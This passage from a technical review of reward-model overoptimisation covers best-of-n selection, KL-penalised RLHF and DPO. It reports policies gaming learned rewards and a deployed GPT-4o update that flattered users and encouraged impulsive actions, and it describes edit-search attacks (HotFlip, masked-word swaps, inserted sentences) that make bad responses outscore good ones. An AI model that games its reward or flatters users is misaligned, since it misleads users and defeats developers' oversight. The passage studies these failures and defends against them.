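Soft selection treats all high scorers alike, whereas Yu and colleagues try to identify the ones whose scores are unreliable. They train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden states on the policy's ordinary responses. The prediction error $a(x,y)$ tends to be small for familiar kinds of response and large for unusual ones. The system then selects the response with the highest

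$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, a(x,y).$$

Training requires only prompts and the policy's own responses, with no labels. The researchers trained the network on GSM8K prompts alone and tested it on three sets of problems. The table gives accuracy at the best pool size, then at $n = 512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
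| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Combining the reward model with the penalty gave the best results on GSM8K, but worse results than using the penalty alone on the two harder sets. The penalty measures only how typical an answer looks, not whether it is correct, so this is stronger evidence that the reward model did badly on those problems than that the penalty is good. Some of the gain may also come from format. In the paper's example, the reward model scored highest a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct one that followed it.

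The network works less well if it predicts too accurately, because its error then no longer distinguishes unfamiliar responses from familiar ones. A larger version predicted the hidden states with about half the error, but final accuracy was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the smaller versions. Accuracy was also lower, at 74.9% at best, when the network learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features.

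This kind of penalty should work best against odd responses. It helps less against a fluent answer with a subtle mistake, which may look typical, and it will sometimes reject a good answer because it is original.

### Choosing a cap on the pool size

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer responses. Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each combination of reward model and task in half. On one half, they checked whether the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than average. If so, they capped $n$ at the value that worked best on that half; otherwise, they left it at 32. They measured the effect on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

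Across all 65 combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 points over best-of-32, and a soft best-of-$n$ rule based on ranks raised it by 0.68. On the six coding combinations with unreliable top scores, both methods raised it by 9.2 points. The similar gains make sense because both methods reduce the influence of the highest scores, and neither can identify which of those scores are wrong. The cap requires less compute.

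Checking the top scores and measuring ordinary ranking accuracy predicted about equally well where a cap would help. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.983 and 0.972, a difference that chance could explain. The test was small, with only nine clear cases of benefit among 130 halves. A reward model could still have excellent general accuracy and a bad top 1%, but the public data did not contain such a model.

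Yano and colleagues propose a way to cap the number of responses without knowing the correct answers. Their method fits two bell curves to a prompt's scores as they come in and assumes that the higher-scoring curve represents correct responses. If the lower-scoring curve is wider, the method estimates $n^\star$ and stops drawing responses once it has that many, but never before 32. On the reward model with the most frequent declines, the method improved accuracy in the cases where quality fell and drew fewer responses.

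The assumption that the higher curve is for correct responses would fail for reward models such as Starling, which ranked wrong programs above right ones more often than not on coding. This can't be detected from the scores alone. In Gui and colleagues' comparison, a different measure based only on the spread of the top scores did worse than guessing (0.355), so it seems wise to check at least a sample of answers for each new task and policy.

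### Sampled responses and attacked ones

All these studies select among responses that a policy produced on its own, whereas an edit search keeps constructing responses until one outscores the chosen response. A reward model can therefore fail the ranking condition badly and still select well. For example, edit searches by Tamber and colleagues made 57% to 90% of rejected responses outscore the chosen one under the 3B Skywork-V2 model. Yet when the same model selected among Qwen's answers to the MATH-500 problems, accuracy peaked at $n = 160$ and was only 0.1 points lower at $n = 256$, well within the margin of error.

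The two results are compatible because a single high-scoring bad text breaks the ranking condition, but such texts harm selection only if the policy writes them often enough to appear in the pool. If a policy produces a particular kind of high-scoring nonsense once in a million responses, about 0.006% of 64-response pools will contain it.

Passing an attack test would not guarantee good selection either. The reward models that chose wrong programs did so without any attack, because the policies generated polished but incorrect code often enough for it to rank first among 32 responses.

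## What happens when a policy is trained against the reward model

Best-of-$n$ selection can return a bad response only if it is among the $n$ responses the policy sampled. Training changes how often the policy produces such a response, so one that the reward model overrates but that is too rare to affect selection can in theory come to dominate the policy's output. Whether it does depends on the strength of the KL penalty and on whether the policy ever samples the response during training.

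### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\Big[r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big].$$

To find the policy that maximises it, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving the first equation for the score gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

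$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a bad response has a reference probability of one in a million and scores 10 above all the others, which tie.

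| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{10/\beta}$ | Probability of the bad response at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.7 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.5 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Best-of-64 would return this response at most 0.0064% of the time, because it would rarely be among the 64 samples. The optimum has no such limit, and halving $\beta$ squares the factor, so a modest change in the penalty can raise the response from a negligible share of the policy's output to nearly all of it.

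Ordinary tests would hardly detect this error. If all the other scores are correct, the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses is 0.0001, and the bad response appears in only about two of every million random pairs. Yet at $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal policy writes that response almost every time. A reward model with very low average error can therefore lead to high regret (the quality lost compared with the best possible policy), because the error is averaged over the reference model's responses and the trained policy writes different ones.

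Developers often use much smaller values of $\beta$. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies with $\beta = 0.005$ on scores with a standard deviation of about 1. At that setting, a score advantage of 0.1 has the same effect on the optimal policy as an advantage of 10 at $\beta = 0.5$. If policies reached the optimum, even small scoring errors on very rare responses would ruin them.

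### Why training stops short of the optimum

A policy learns only from the responses it writes. Each RLHF run by Tamber and colleagues used about 330,000 responses. If every response had a one-in-a-million chance of containing the same exploitable trick, a run would have only a 28% chance of producing it at least once. If the trick worked on only one prompt, and the policy wrote four responses to that prompt, the chance would be 0.0004%.

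Finding an overscored response once may not be enough for the policy to learn to exploit it. Some training algorithms, including group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scale scores by their spread within a group, as in TOMPA. Amazon's *Rufus-Air* calculates that if one response in a group of 16 beats 15 tied ones, its advantage is 3.75 whether it wins by 1.0 or by 0.1. A huge error then has no more effect on the first update than a small one. This scaling also makes small errors more harmful, because a trivial overestimate counts as much as a real improvement.

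Wang and colleagues measured how close training comes to the optimum. They changed a reward model's score for one feature of the text and tracked how often the policy used that feature. At the optimum, the policy's response to a small change in score should be proportional to $1/\beta$. But the initial response did not depend on $\beta$, and it later levelled off at about half the predicted size. In their experiments, training behaved as if $\beta$ were larger by roughly 0.003 to 0.007.

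That hidden restraint is too weak to prevent the rare error in the worked example. Raising $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.01 increases the score advantage the bad response needs only from 0.1 to 0.2. The policy is protected because it almost never writes that response. This protection fails when a series of more common responses leads to the bad one, each scoring a little higher than the last. This can happen with formatting, since a policy that sometimes writes three headers will occasionally write five. After 600 steps of training, the policies that Wang and colleagues used as starting points averaged about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers per response.

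### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

The worked example has one error of fixed size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors that can be arbitrarily large. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the score as true quality plus an error and asks whether a KL penalty guarantees good results.

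The outcome depends on the tail of the reward model's error distribution, which is heavy if the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. With a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score by any amount while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily small. It can do this by producing responses that score above $t$ with probability $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average score. The table gives the KL divergence needed for a gain of at least about 10.

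| Threshold $t$ | Heavy tail, probability $t^{-3}$ | Exponential tail, probability $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, which counts as light, relying on more extreme scores doesn't reduce how far the policy must move from the reference model, because these scores become rarer as fast as they become more valuable. With the heavy tail, the distance required falls almost to zero. The policy in the last row writes an extreme response once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average score has risen by at least 10, but its average quality is no better than before training. The result is catastrophic in that training has failed its purpose, though most users would notice nothing.

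Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but they do not prove that training finds them. They think training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence. Developers could also rule out this failure by bounding the score, but the remaining errors could still be harmful. In the earlier example, reducing the advantage from 10 to 5 lowers the bad response's probability from 99.8% to 2.2% at $\beta = 0.5$, but lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 would raise it back to 99.8%.

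Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are also independent of quality. For quality $v$ and error $e$,

$$e^{(v+e)/\beta}=e^{v/\beta}\,e^{e/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy reweights quality and error separately, so if the averages involved are finite, quality has exactly the same distribution as it would with a perfect reward model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has no upper limit, it then grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

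They acknowledge that the independence assumption is the weak point. In their counterexample, the errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores therefore go to responses in that middle range, and selecting for still higher scores cannot raise quality above it. The one-in-a-million example also violates independence, because the large error falls on a bad response.

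To find out which kind of tail real reward models' scores have, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 short responses from a Llama chatbot, using a small OpenAssistant model and a seven-billion-parameter Starling model. Most of the score distributions looked close to a bell curve, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A gradient-based search for high-scoring text found nothing that would be worth exploiting for a policy trained with a KL penalty. Writing the best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

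This is weak reassurance about rare responses, because a sample of 16,000 has only a 1.6% chance of including a response with a probability of one in a million. TOMPA later found far more extreme scores on other reward models with a longer search. A reward model with a light tail can also be inaccurate. A Starling model of the same size was among those that picked wrong programs in best-of-32 selection. Kwa and colleagues measured tails that looked light, but Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in training. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and quality also explains this fall.

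### What over-trained policies write

Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with over-optimised policies, which mostly wrote good responses with small quirks and rarely succeeded as attacks. In the artificial setting, the policy did best after 50 training steps, but the researchers continued to 150. At that point, only 7.6% of its attacks on the test prompts succeeded by the standard criterion, and fewer by the strict one.

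The policy had nevertheless passed its best point. Average quality can fall because many responses become slightly worse, and few of these will be bad enough to meet the strict criterion, which requires quality near the bottom of the range. A low attack success rate can therefore occur alongside ordinary reward hacking, which appears as a gradual decline in the gold reward.

### A full training run with Rufus-Air

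A larger example is Amazon's *Rufus-Air*, from September 2026, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. Its last training stage used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the two reward models that TOMPA fooled. To shorten the time the policy spent training on a learned reward, Amazon's researchers put this stage after seven others, most of which used rewards that are harder to exploit.

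The researchers first had to find prompts on which the reward model worked. HelpSteer3 prompts were too hard for it to score reliably, so the reward rose slowly while the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following. Prompts with complex instructions or tool use failed for a similar reason, which fits the fact that most reward models score low on precise instructions in RewardBench 2. Training on unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF, an older collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, made the policy worse at coding and instruction following. The researchers then removed examples with empty or broken responses and trained on the remaining 75,815 prompts.

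Training also included a length penalty, partly because earlier stages had made the answers longer without making them more useful. The penalty lowers an over-long response's score only if the reward model scored it above zero. It therefore depends on where zero lies, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. On a prompt where every response scores below zero, extra length is not penalized. That may have mattered here, because the responses that came with the HH-RLHF prompts averaged −4.2 if chosen and −8.4 if rejected, though the policy's own responses could have scored differently.

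The checkpoint that Amazon released came from iteration 29. The table compares it with the model before this stage.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts (win rate) | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing (win rate) | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 90.0 | 90.0 |
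| Seal-0 (web search) | 54.0 | 51.4 |

The policy improved most on open-ended writing, which this stage targeted, and changed little elsewhere. So a reward model that gives very high scores to gibberish can still be useful for training, at least in a run with carefully chosen prompts and a length penalty. On creative writing, the policy still scored below GLM-4.5-Air (60.3), another chatbot built from the same base model.

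During training, the researchers also tracked the reward on held-out Arena-Hard prompts. The same Skywork model assigned these scores, so they could show whether the reward gains extended to new prompts but not whether the responses had improved. The final win rates are better evidence because they come from a different judge. However, that judge is a language model that may share the reward model's bias toward polished text, and the comparison includes no human ratings.

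### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several of them should make each mistake harder to exploit. Suppose one of five reward models overrates the bad response in the worked example by 10 and the others score it correctly. The mean overrates it by 2, and the median does not overrate it at all. At $\beta = 0.5$, replacing the flawed model with the mean of all five cuts the bad response's probability at the optimum from 99.8% to about 0.005%. If all five overrate the response by 10, the mean and median do too, and the probability stays at 99.8%.

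Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2023 with two kinds of ensembles, each made of five reward models. The members of one kind differed in their pretraining seed, while the members of the other shared a pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Scores from different reward models are not comparable if each has its own arbitrary zero, so the researchers added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every model's scores towards the same centre.

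The more varied ensembles worked better. In best-of-$n$ selection on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the original policy's 90% of the time when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately. The win rate was 87.3% when members shared a pretrained network and 85.3% for an average single reward model. Whether the members' scores were combined by the mean, the median or more cautious rules made little difference.

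In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles of separately pretrained reward models, where it occurred only with the smallest models. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, revealed more reward hacking than evaluation with the larger reward model. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward model can therefore lead researchers to underestimate reward hacking.

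The ensembles also failed to prevent five habits that all their members rewarded. Policies trained for helpfulness wrote about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's members tend to give different scores to responses near the boundary between good and bad, but can all give similar, wrong scores to text far from the training data.

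Pretraining five networks takes a lot of compute, so later researchers have looked for ways to get variety with less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including putting multiple scoring heads on one shared network, using small trainable add-ons called LoRA adapters, and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. It cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads. However, heads and adapters on a shared network all inherit the same pretraining errors, and differences in pretraining were the source of variation that helped most in the 2023 experiments.

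More varied judges do not remove the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, an ensemble of evaluators produced a smoother reward curve than self-evaluation, but accuracy still fell late in training.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for a warning sign that does not depend on disagreement. They train a reward model to compress each response into a short list of numbers that keeps mainly the information relevant to preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking usually lay far from the reference model's responses in this compressed space. They penalise that distance during training and use the share of outlying responses to decide when to stop. They argue that the usual KL penalty is too restrictive because it discourages every change in token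 probabilities, including harmless rewording. Their distance penalty may miss fluent answers with hidden mistakes, as may the penalty Yu and colleagues used in best-of-$n$ selection.

### Forecasting the effect of a change to the reward model

Developers usually discover what a changed reward model does to a policy only after another training run. The formula for the optimum suggests a shortcut. If a developer changes the score of each response by a small amount $\Delta r$, the optimum multiplies its probability by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$ and rescales. The average amount of any feature $f$, such as length or the number of list items, then changes by approximately

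$$\Delta s\approx\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)\big].$$

The covariance is across the responses to one prompt, and the outer average is over prompts. At the optimum $\kappa$ is $1/\beta$, while early in training it depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt have ten list items and half have none, and the change lowers the scores of the responses with lists by 0.2. The covariance is −0.5, so the formula predicts fewer list items. If the responses with lists are also longer, it predicts shorter responses too, even though the change didn't target length.

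In November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested these forecasts in 54 training runs, fixing every forecast before the runs began. They used a control reward model and eight altered ones that gave more or less credit to headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They trained six policies against each reward model for 200 steps, starting from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

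Two of the altered reward models caused runaway growth in response length. Both gave more credit for closing summaries and less for headers, and 48% and 30% of the responses reached the length limit. The researchers excluded these two from the main analysis under a rule set in advance. For the other six, the forecasts agreed in direction across all six policies in 20 of 24 cases, and all 20 were right. The forecasts explained 82% of the measured change, compared with 50% for a method that added up the value of each feature separately. For three real upgrades of the reward model, they explained 66%.

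The separate-value method did worse partly because the features interact. Deleting the headers and bold text from a response lowered the reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and deleting the list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting both lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum. A response with either kind of formatting keeps most of the bonus, so a developer who removes the reward for headers may get more lists instead.

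Quality was harder to forecast than style. Wang and colleagues used the same formula to rank the changes by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold rewards. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranking almost matched the actual one (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200, the ranking of the artificial changes had reversed, though the real upgrades kept their order. A developer who judges a new reward model from a short trial could therefore choose one that does worse in a full run. Two Skywork reward models supplied the gold reward, so the results do not cover any errors those models share with the proxy.

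### DPO's implicit reward

DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy contains one. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect their order. The second term can be calculated for any policy $\pi$ and is called its implicit reward. The ranking condition then becomes

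$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\le\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\quad\text{for every }y'\in\mathcal{E}(y_r).$$

If the ranking condition is violated, training has multiplied the probability of some edited rejected response by a larger factor than the probability of the chosen one. The edited response may still be far less likely than the chosen one. Suppose training raises the chosen response's probability from 1% to 2% and the probability of a string of gibberish from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-28}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, their implicit rewards are 0.07 and 0.46, so the condition fails, but the policy will practically never write the gibberish. The failure matters if developers use the implicit reward to score other text, such as when they label new pairs for another round of DPO.

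A language model can learn to rank responses accurately without being able to write correct ones. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to prefer Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model's implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model could not write a single correct route.

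The same study compares implicit rewards with ordinary reward models trained on the same data from the same language models. In a small test, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the ordinary reward models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

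The result is so far below chance because an implicit reward depends on the probability of each token. Raising the probability of one way to agree lowers the probability of other ways, so a paraphrase of the chosen response can lose reward. An ordinary reward model instead scores a hidden state, which tends to be similar for responses that mean the same thing. The table gives accuracy for more realistic data, averaged over six language models.

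| Training data | Test | Ordinary reward model (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Similar pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths in different wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit rewards were much more sensitive to wording but generalised better from chat to maths and code. The study gives no explanation for this. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller disadvantage. Across five tests on unfamiliar data, DPO's implicit reward was on average 3% less accurate than an ordinary reward model, and 7% less accurate at worst.

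Policies trained with DPO also get worse when optimised too far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied $\beta$ and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described this pattern well.

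With a weak penalty, the best results often came after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, which trains toward a fixed margin instead of widening it indefinitely. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

No policy in these runs received a score for a new response, so exploiting a scorer during training can't be the cause. Rafailov and colleagues blame the lack of constraints in the training data, since many different policies can fit the same pairs. The implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs also poorly predicted the quality of the policy's summaries. Developers who stop DPO when ranking accuracy peaks may therefore miss the best checkpoint.

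### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Developers rarely publish accounts of reward problems in products. One exception is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update to GPT-4o that reached all ChatGPT users by April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

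The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and said the model's memory of past conversations may also have contributed in some cases.

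OpenAI launched the new model after its usual checks. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results.

This is a clear case of a proxy improving while the developer's real goal suffered. It is weaker evidence of a reward model scoring responses incorrectly, because OpenAI does not report that any reward model scored a rejected response above a chosen one. If users did prefer the flattering answers, a reward model that scored those answers higher would have predicted their ratings correctly, and the mistake was giving those ratings too much influence. Even a reward model that scored the chosen response higher in every pair those users labelled would not have prevented that mistake.

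A forecast like the one Wang and colleagues tested might have revealed the shift before training, since it uses sample responses and their scores under the old and new rewards. But it also needs a measure of the behaviour in question, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

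## Changing the reward model so that the ranking holds

KL penalties, smaller pools and early stopping limit how much a policy or a selection rule can exploit a reward model, but they don't correct its mistaken scores. Most methods for correcting the scores add bad responses to the training data so that the reward model learns to score them low. One method instead changes the scoring head of a finished reward model without any training.

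### Penalising edits that raise the score

Tamber and colleagues trained reward models on the kinds of manipulation that they also used as attacks. For each response $y$ in a batch, they make a manipulated copy $y'$ with one random change, one HotFlip swap or one inserted sentence. To the Bradley-Terry loss they add a squared hinge penalty, which in symbols is

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

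The penalty is zero if the copy scores no higher than the original, and $w$ sets its weight. If one edit raises the rejected response's score in the earlier example from 0.5 to 0.8, the penalty is 0.045 at the medium weight for random changes and HotFlip swaps ($w = 0.5$), compared with a loss of 0.20 on the pair itself. At the highest weight for HotFlip swaps ($w = 16$), the penalty is 1.44.

This requirement is stricter than the ranking condition, which allows a rejected response to gain points as long as it stays below the chosen one. If no single edit could raise the score of any text, no series of edits could either, and every edit search would fail. Training does not achieve this because it covers only single edits to responses in the dataset, and a text that has gone through 50 edits is unlike any of them. Also, because the penalty is squared, its gradient is proportional to the increase,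 so training corrects a rise of 0.03 only a tenth as strongly as a rise of 0.3. A beam search can still succeed by adding up many small rises.

Another of their methods shifts the embeddings instead of the words. Training can move an embedding slightly in any direction, including to points that match no real token. If $E$ stands for the embeddings of a prompt and its two responses, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the Bradley-Terry loss, training minimises

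$$\mathcal{L}(E) + \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(E+\delta).$$

The second term is the loss under the worst shift of size at most $\varepsilon$. Finding the exact worst case would take too long, so the researchers use one-step projected gradient descent (PGD): they start from a random shift, take one gradient step that increases the loss, and pull the result back within the limit. This step acts directly on the order of the two responses, because any shift that increases the loss narrows or reverses the margin between them.

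Tamber and colleagues also tried aligning the scores of paraphrases, using the same kind of squared difference as Wu and colleagues in the reWordBench study. Their combined method leaves out paraphrases and uses embedding shifts with three text manipulations: random changes, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences. To save computation, it applies only one of the three manipulations, picked at random, to each response.

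### Which defences transfer to other attacks

For each method, the researchers chose the medium strength that gave the lowest ordinary loss on held-out pairs. They also tried a weaker and a stronger setting, both with lower loss than the undefended model. The table shows attack success against the three-billion-parameter reward model at medium strength, with the average number of search steps in brackets. Accuracy is the average over RewardBench 2 and PPE, a set of human preference pairs.

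| Training | Random changes | HotFlip | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% | 63.3 |
| Random changes | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% | 63.0 |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% | 63.2 |
| Embedding shifts | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% | 63.3 |
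| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% | 62.7 |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9 |

Training on random changes also made HotFlip attacks harder, and training on HotFlip swaps made random attacks harder. Training on inserted sentences helped against both, although it included no edits to individual words. A plausible reason is that all three teach the reward model not to give higher scores to visibly damaged text. The benefit does not extend to every scoring model, since HotFlip's success rate against the reranker rose from 97.9% to 100% after training on inserted sentences.

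Training on edits, by contrast, barely reduced the success of inserted sentences, and embedding shifts raised it to about 4% at both the weaker and stronger settings. This matters less for reward models, since few insertions succeeded against them to begin with. For the reranker, training on insertions cut their success from 21.1% to 0.2%, far lower than any other single method did.

Masked-model swaps remain the main problem. Combined training raised the average number of steps from 49 to 83, but 291 of the 300 rejected responses still ended up scoring higher than the chosen one. This is the clearest test of an unfamiliar attack, because none of the training methods used these swaps. A reward model trained to give damaged text lower scores is unlikely to penalize a replacement word that fits its context, because the text doesn't look damaged. These swaps also produce the text closest to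 a policy's own writing.

The combination had the best overall results at medium strength, but stronger training with HotFlip swaps alone did better against edits. At the highest penalty weight, random changes succeeded 30.3% of the time, HotFlip swaps 42.0% and masked-model swaps 89.7%. Average accuracy was 62.8, and insertions still succeeded in 1.04% of trials. The weight of the penalty seems to matter more than the variety of manipulations for resisting edits.

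Ordinary preference data can provide similar protection. The 3B Skywork-V2 model, trained on 26 million pairs with no known adversarial training, is about as resistant to edits as the combined model and much more accurate. Adversarial training requires far fewer resources (about nine hours on four GPUs for the 3B model), but nobody has shown how much it would add to a reward model trained on that much data.

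Paraphrases gave little protection here, despite the gains on reWordBench. The two studies tested different things, since reWordBench mostly makes the same change to both responses and an edit search improves only one. The weight may also matter. It was about 0.001 here at medium strength and 10 in the earlier study, but these values aren't directly comparable because the main losses differ.

### Training a policy on the repaired reward model

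To test whether resistance to edits helps in RLHF, Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against three reward models of the same size. One was ordinary, and the other two had combined training, one at medium strength and one at high. The KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0.01 or 0.02. Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The last two columns give wins and losses against the policy trained on the ordinary reward model, and the rest were ties.

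| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | PPE | Held-out loss | Wins–losses, β = 0.01 | Wins–losses, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3 | 63.4 | 0.157 | – | – |
| Medium strength | 71.4 | 64.2 | 0.154 | 46.3%–42.6% | 46.1%–39.9% |
| High strength | 70.3 | 63.9 | 0.158 | 46.5%–42.5% | 45.8%–38.9% |

The improvements are statistically significant but small. On a scale from −2 to 2, the policies trained with the repaired reward models led by 0.07 at the lower penalty and 0.10 at the higher one. They also tended to stay closer to the reference model, and the policy trained at high strength stayed closest.

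Better accuracy on ordinary pairs is unlikely to explain why the policies trained with the medium- and high-strength reward models won. The medium-strength model is more accurate than the ordinary one, so accuracy alone might explain its policy's lead. But the high-strength model's policy won by about the same amount, even though that model has the same RewardBench 2 score as the ordinary model, a slightly higher PPE score and a slightly worse held-out loss.

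That doesn't prove that robustness is the cause. The researchers ran their attacks on the 3B reward models and reused the 3B training settings for the 8B ones, so they didn't measure how robust the 8B models were. If robustness were the cause, the high-strength model should also have produced a better policy than the medium-strength one, but the two policies did not differ significantly. The significance tests cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, and the variation between runs could easily be as large as the 0.07 lead.

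Staying closer to the reference model can't by itself explain the gain from the repaired reward model. With the ordinary reward model, doubling $\beta$ also kept the policy closer to the reference, but the policy's lead over the untrained starting policy fell from 0.29 to 0.21. With the medium-strength repaired model, the lead was 0.34 at the lower $\beta$ and 0.32 at the higher one, so the repair evidently also improved the changes that training made to the policy.

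The same comparison casts some doubt on the claim that the repair reduced reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty acts much like stopping earlier. If the ordinary policy had passed its best point, a stronger penalty should have helped it. The policy did worse instead, so the ordinary reward model was probably still useful at $\beta = 0.01$. These runs are better evidence that the repair modestly improved normal training than that it prevented collapse. The judge was also a language model, so it may miss some of the same faults as the reward models.

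### Retraining on Adv-RM's attacks

Bukharin and colleagues used their attacker's responses as the rejected responses in new preference pairs. Each chosen response was an ordinary one from the starting policy, with an above-average score from the target reward model. People didn't check the pairs, so a label was wrong whenever the attack had failed to produce a worse response. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded.

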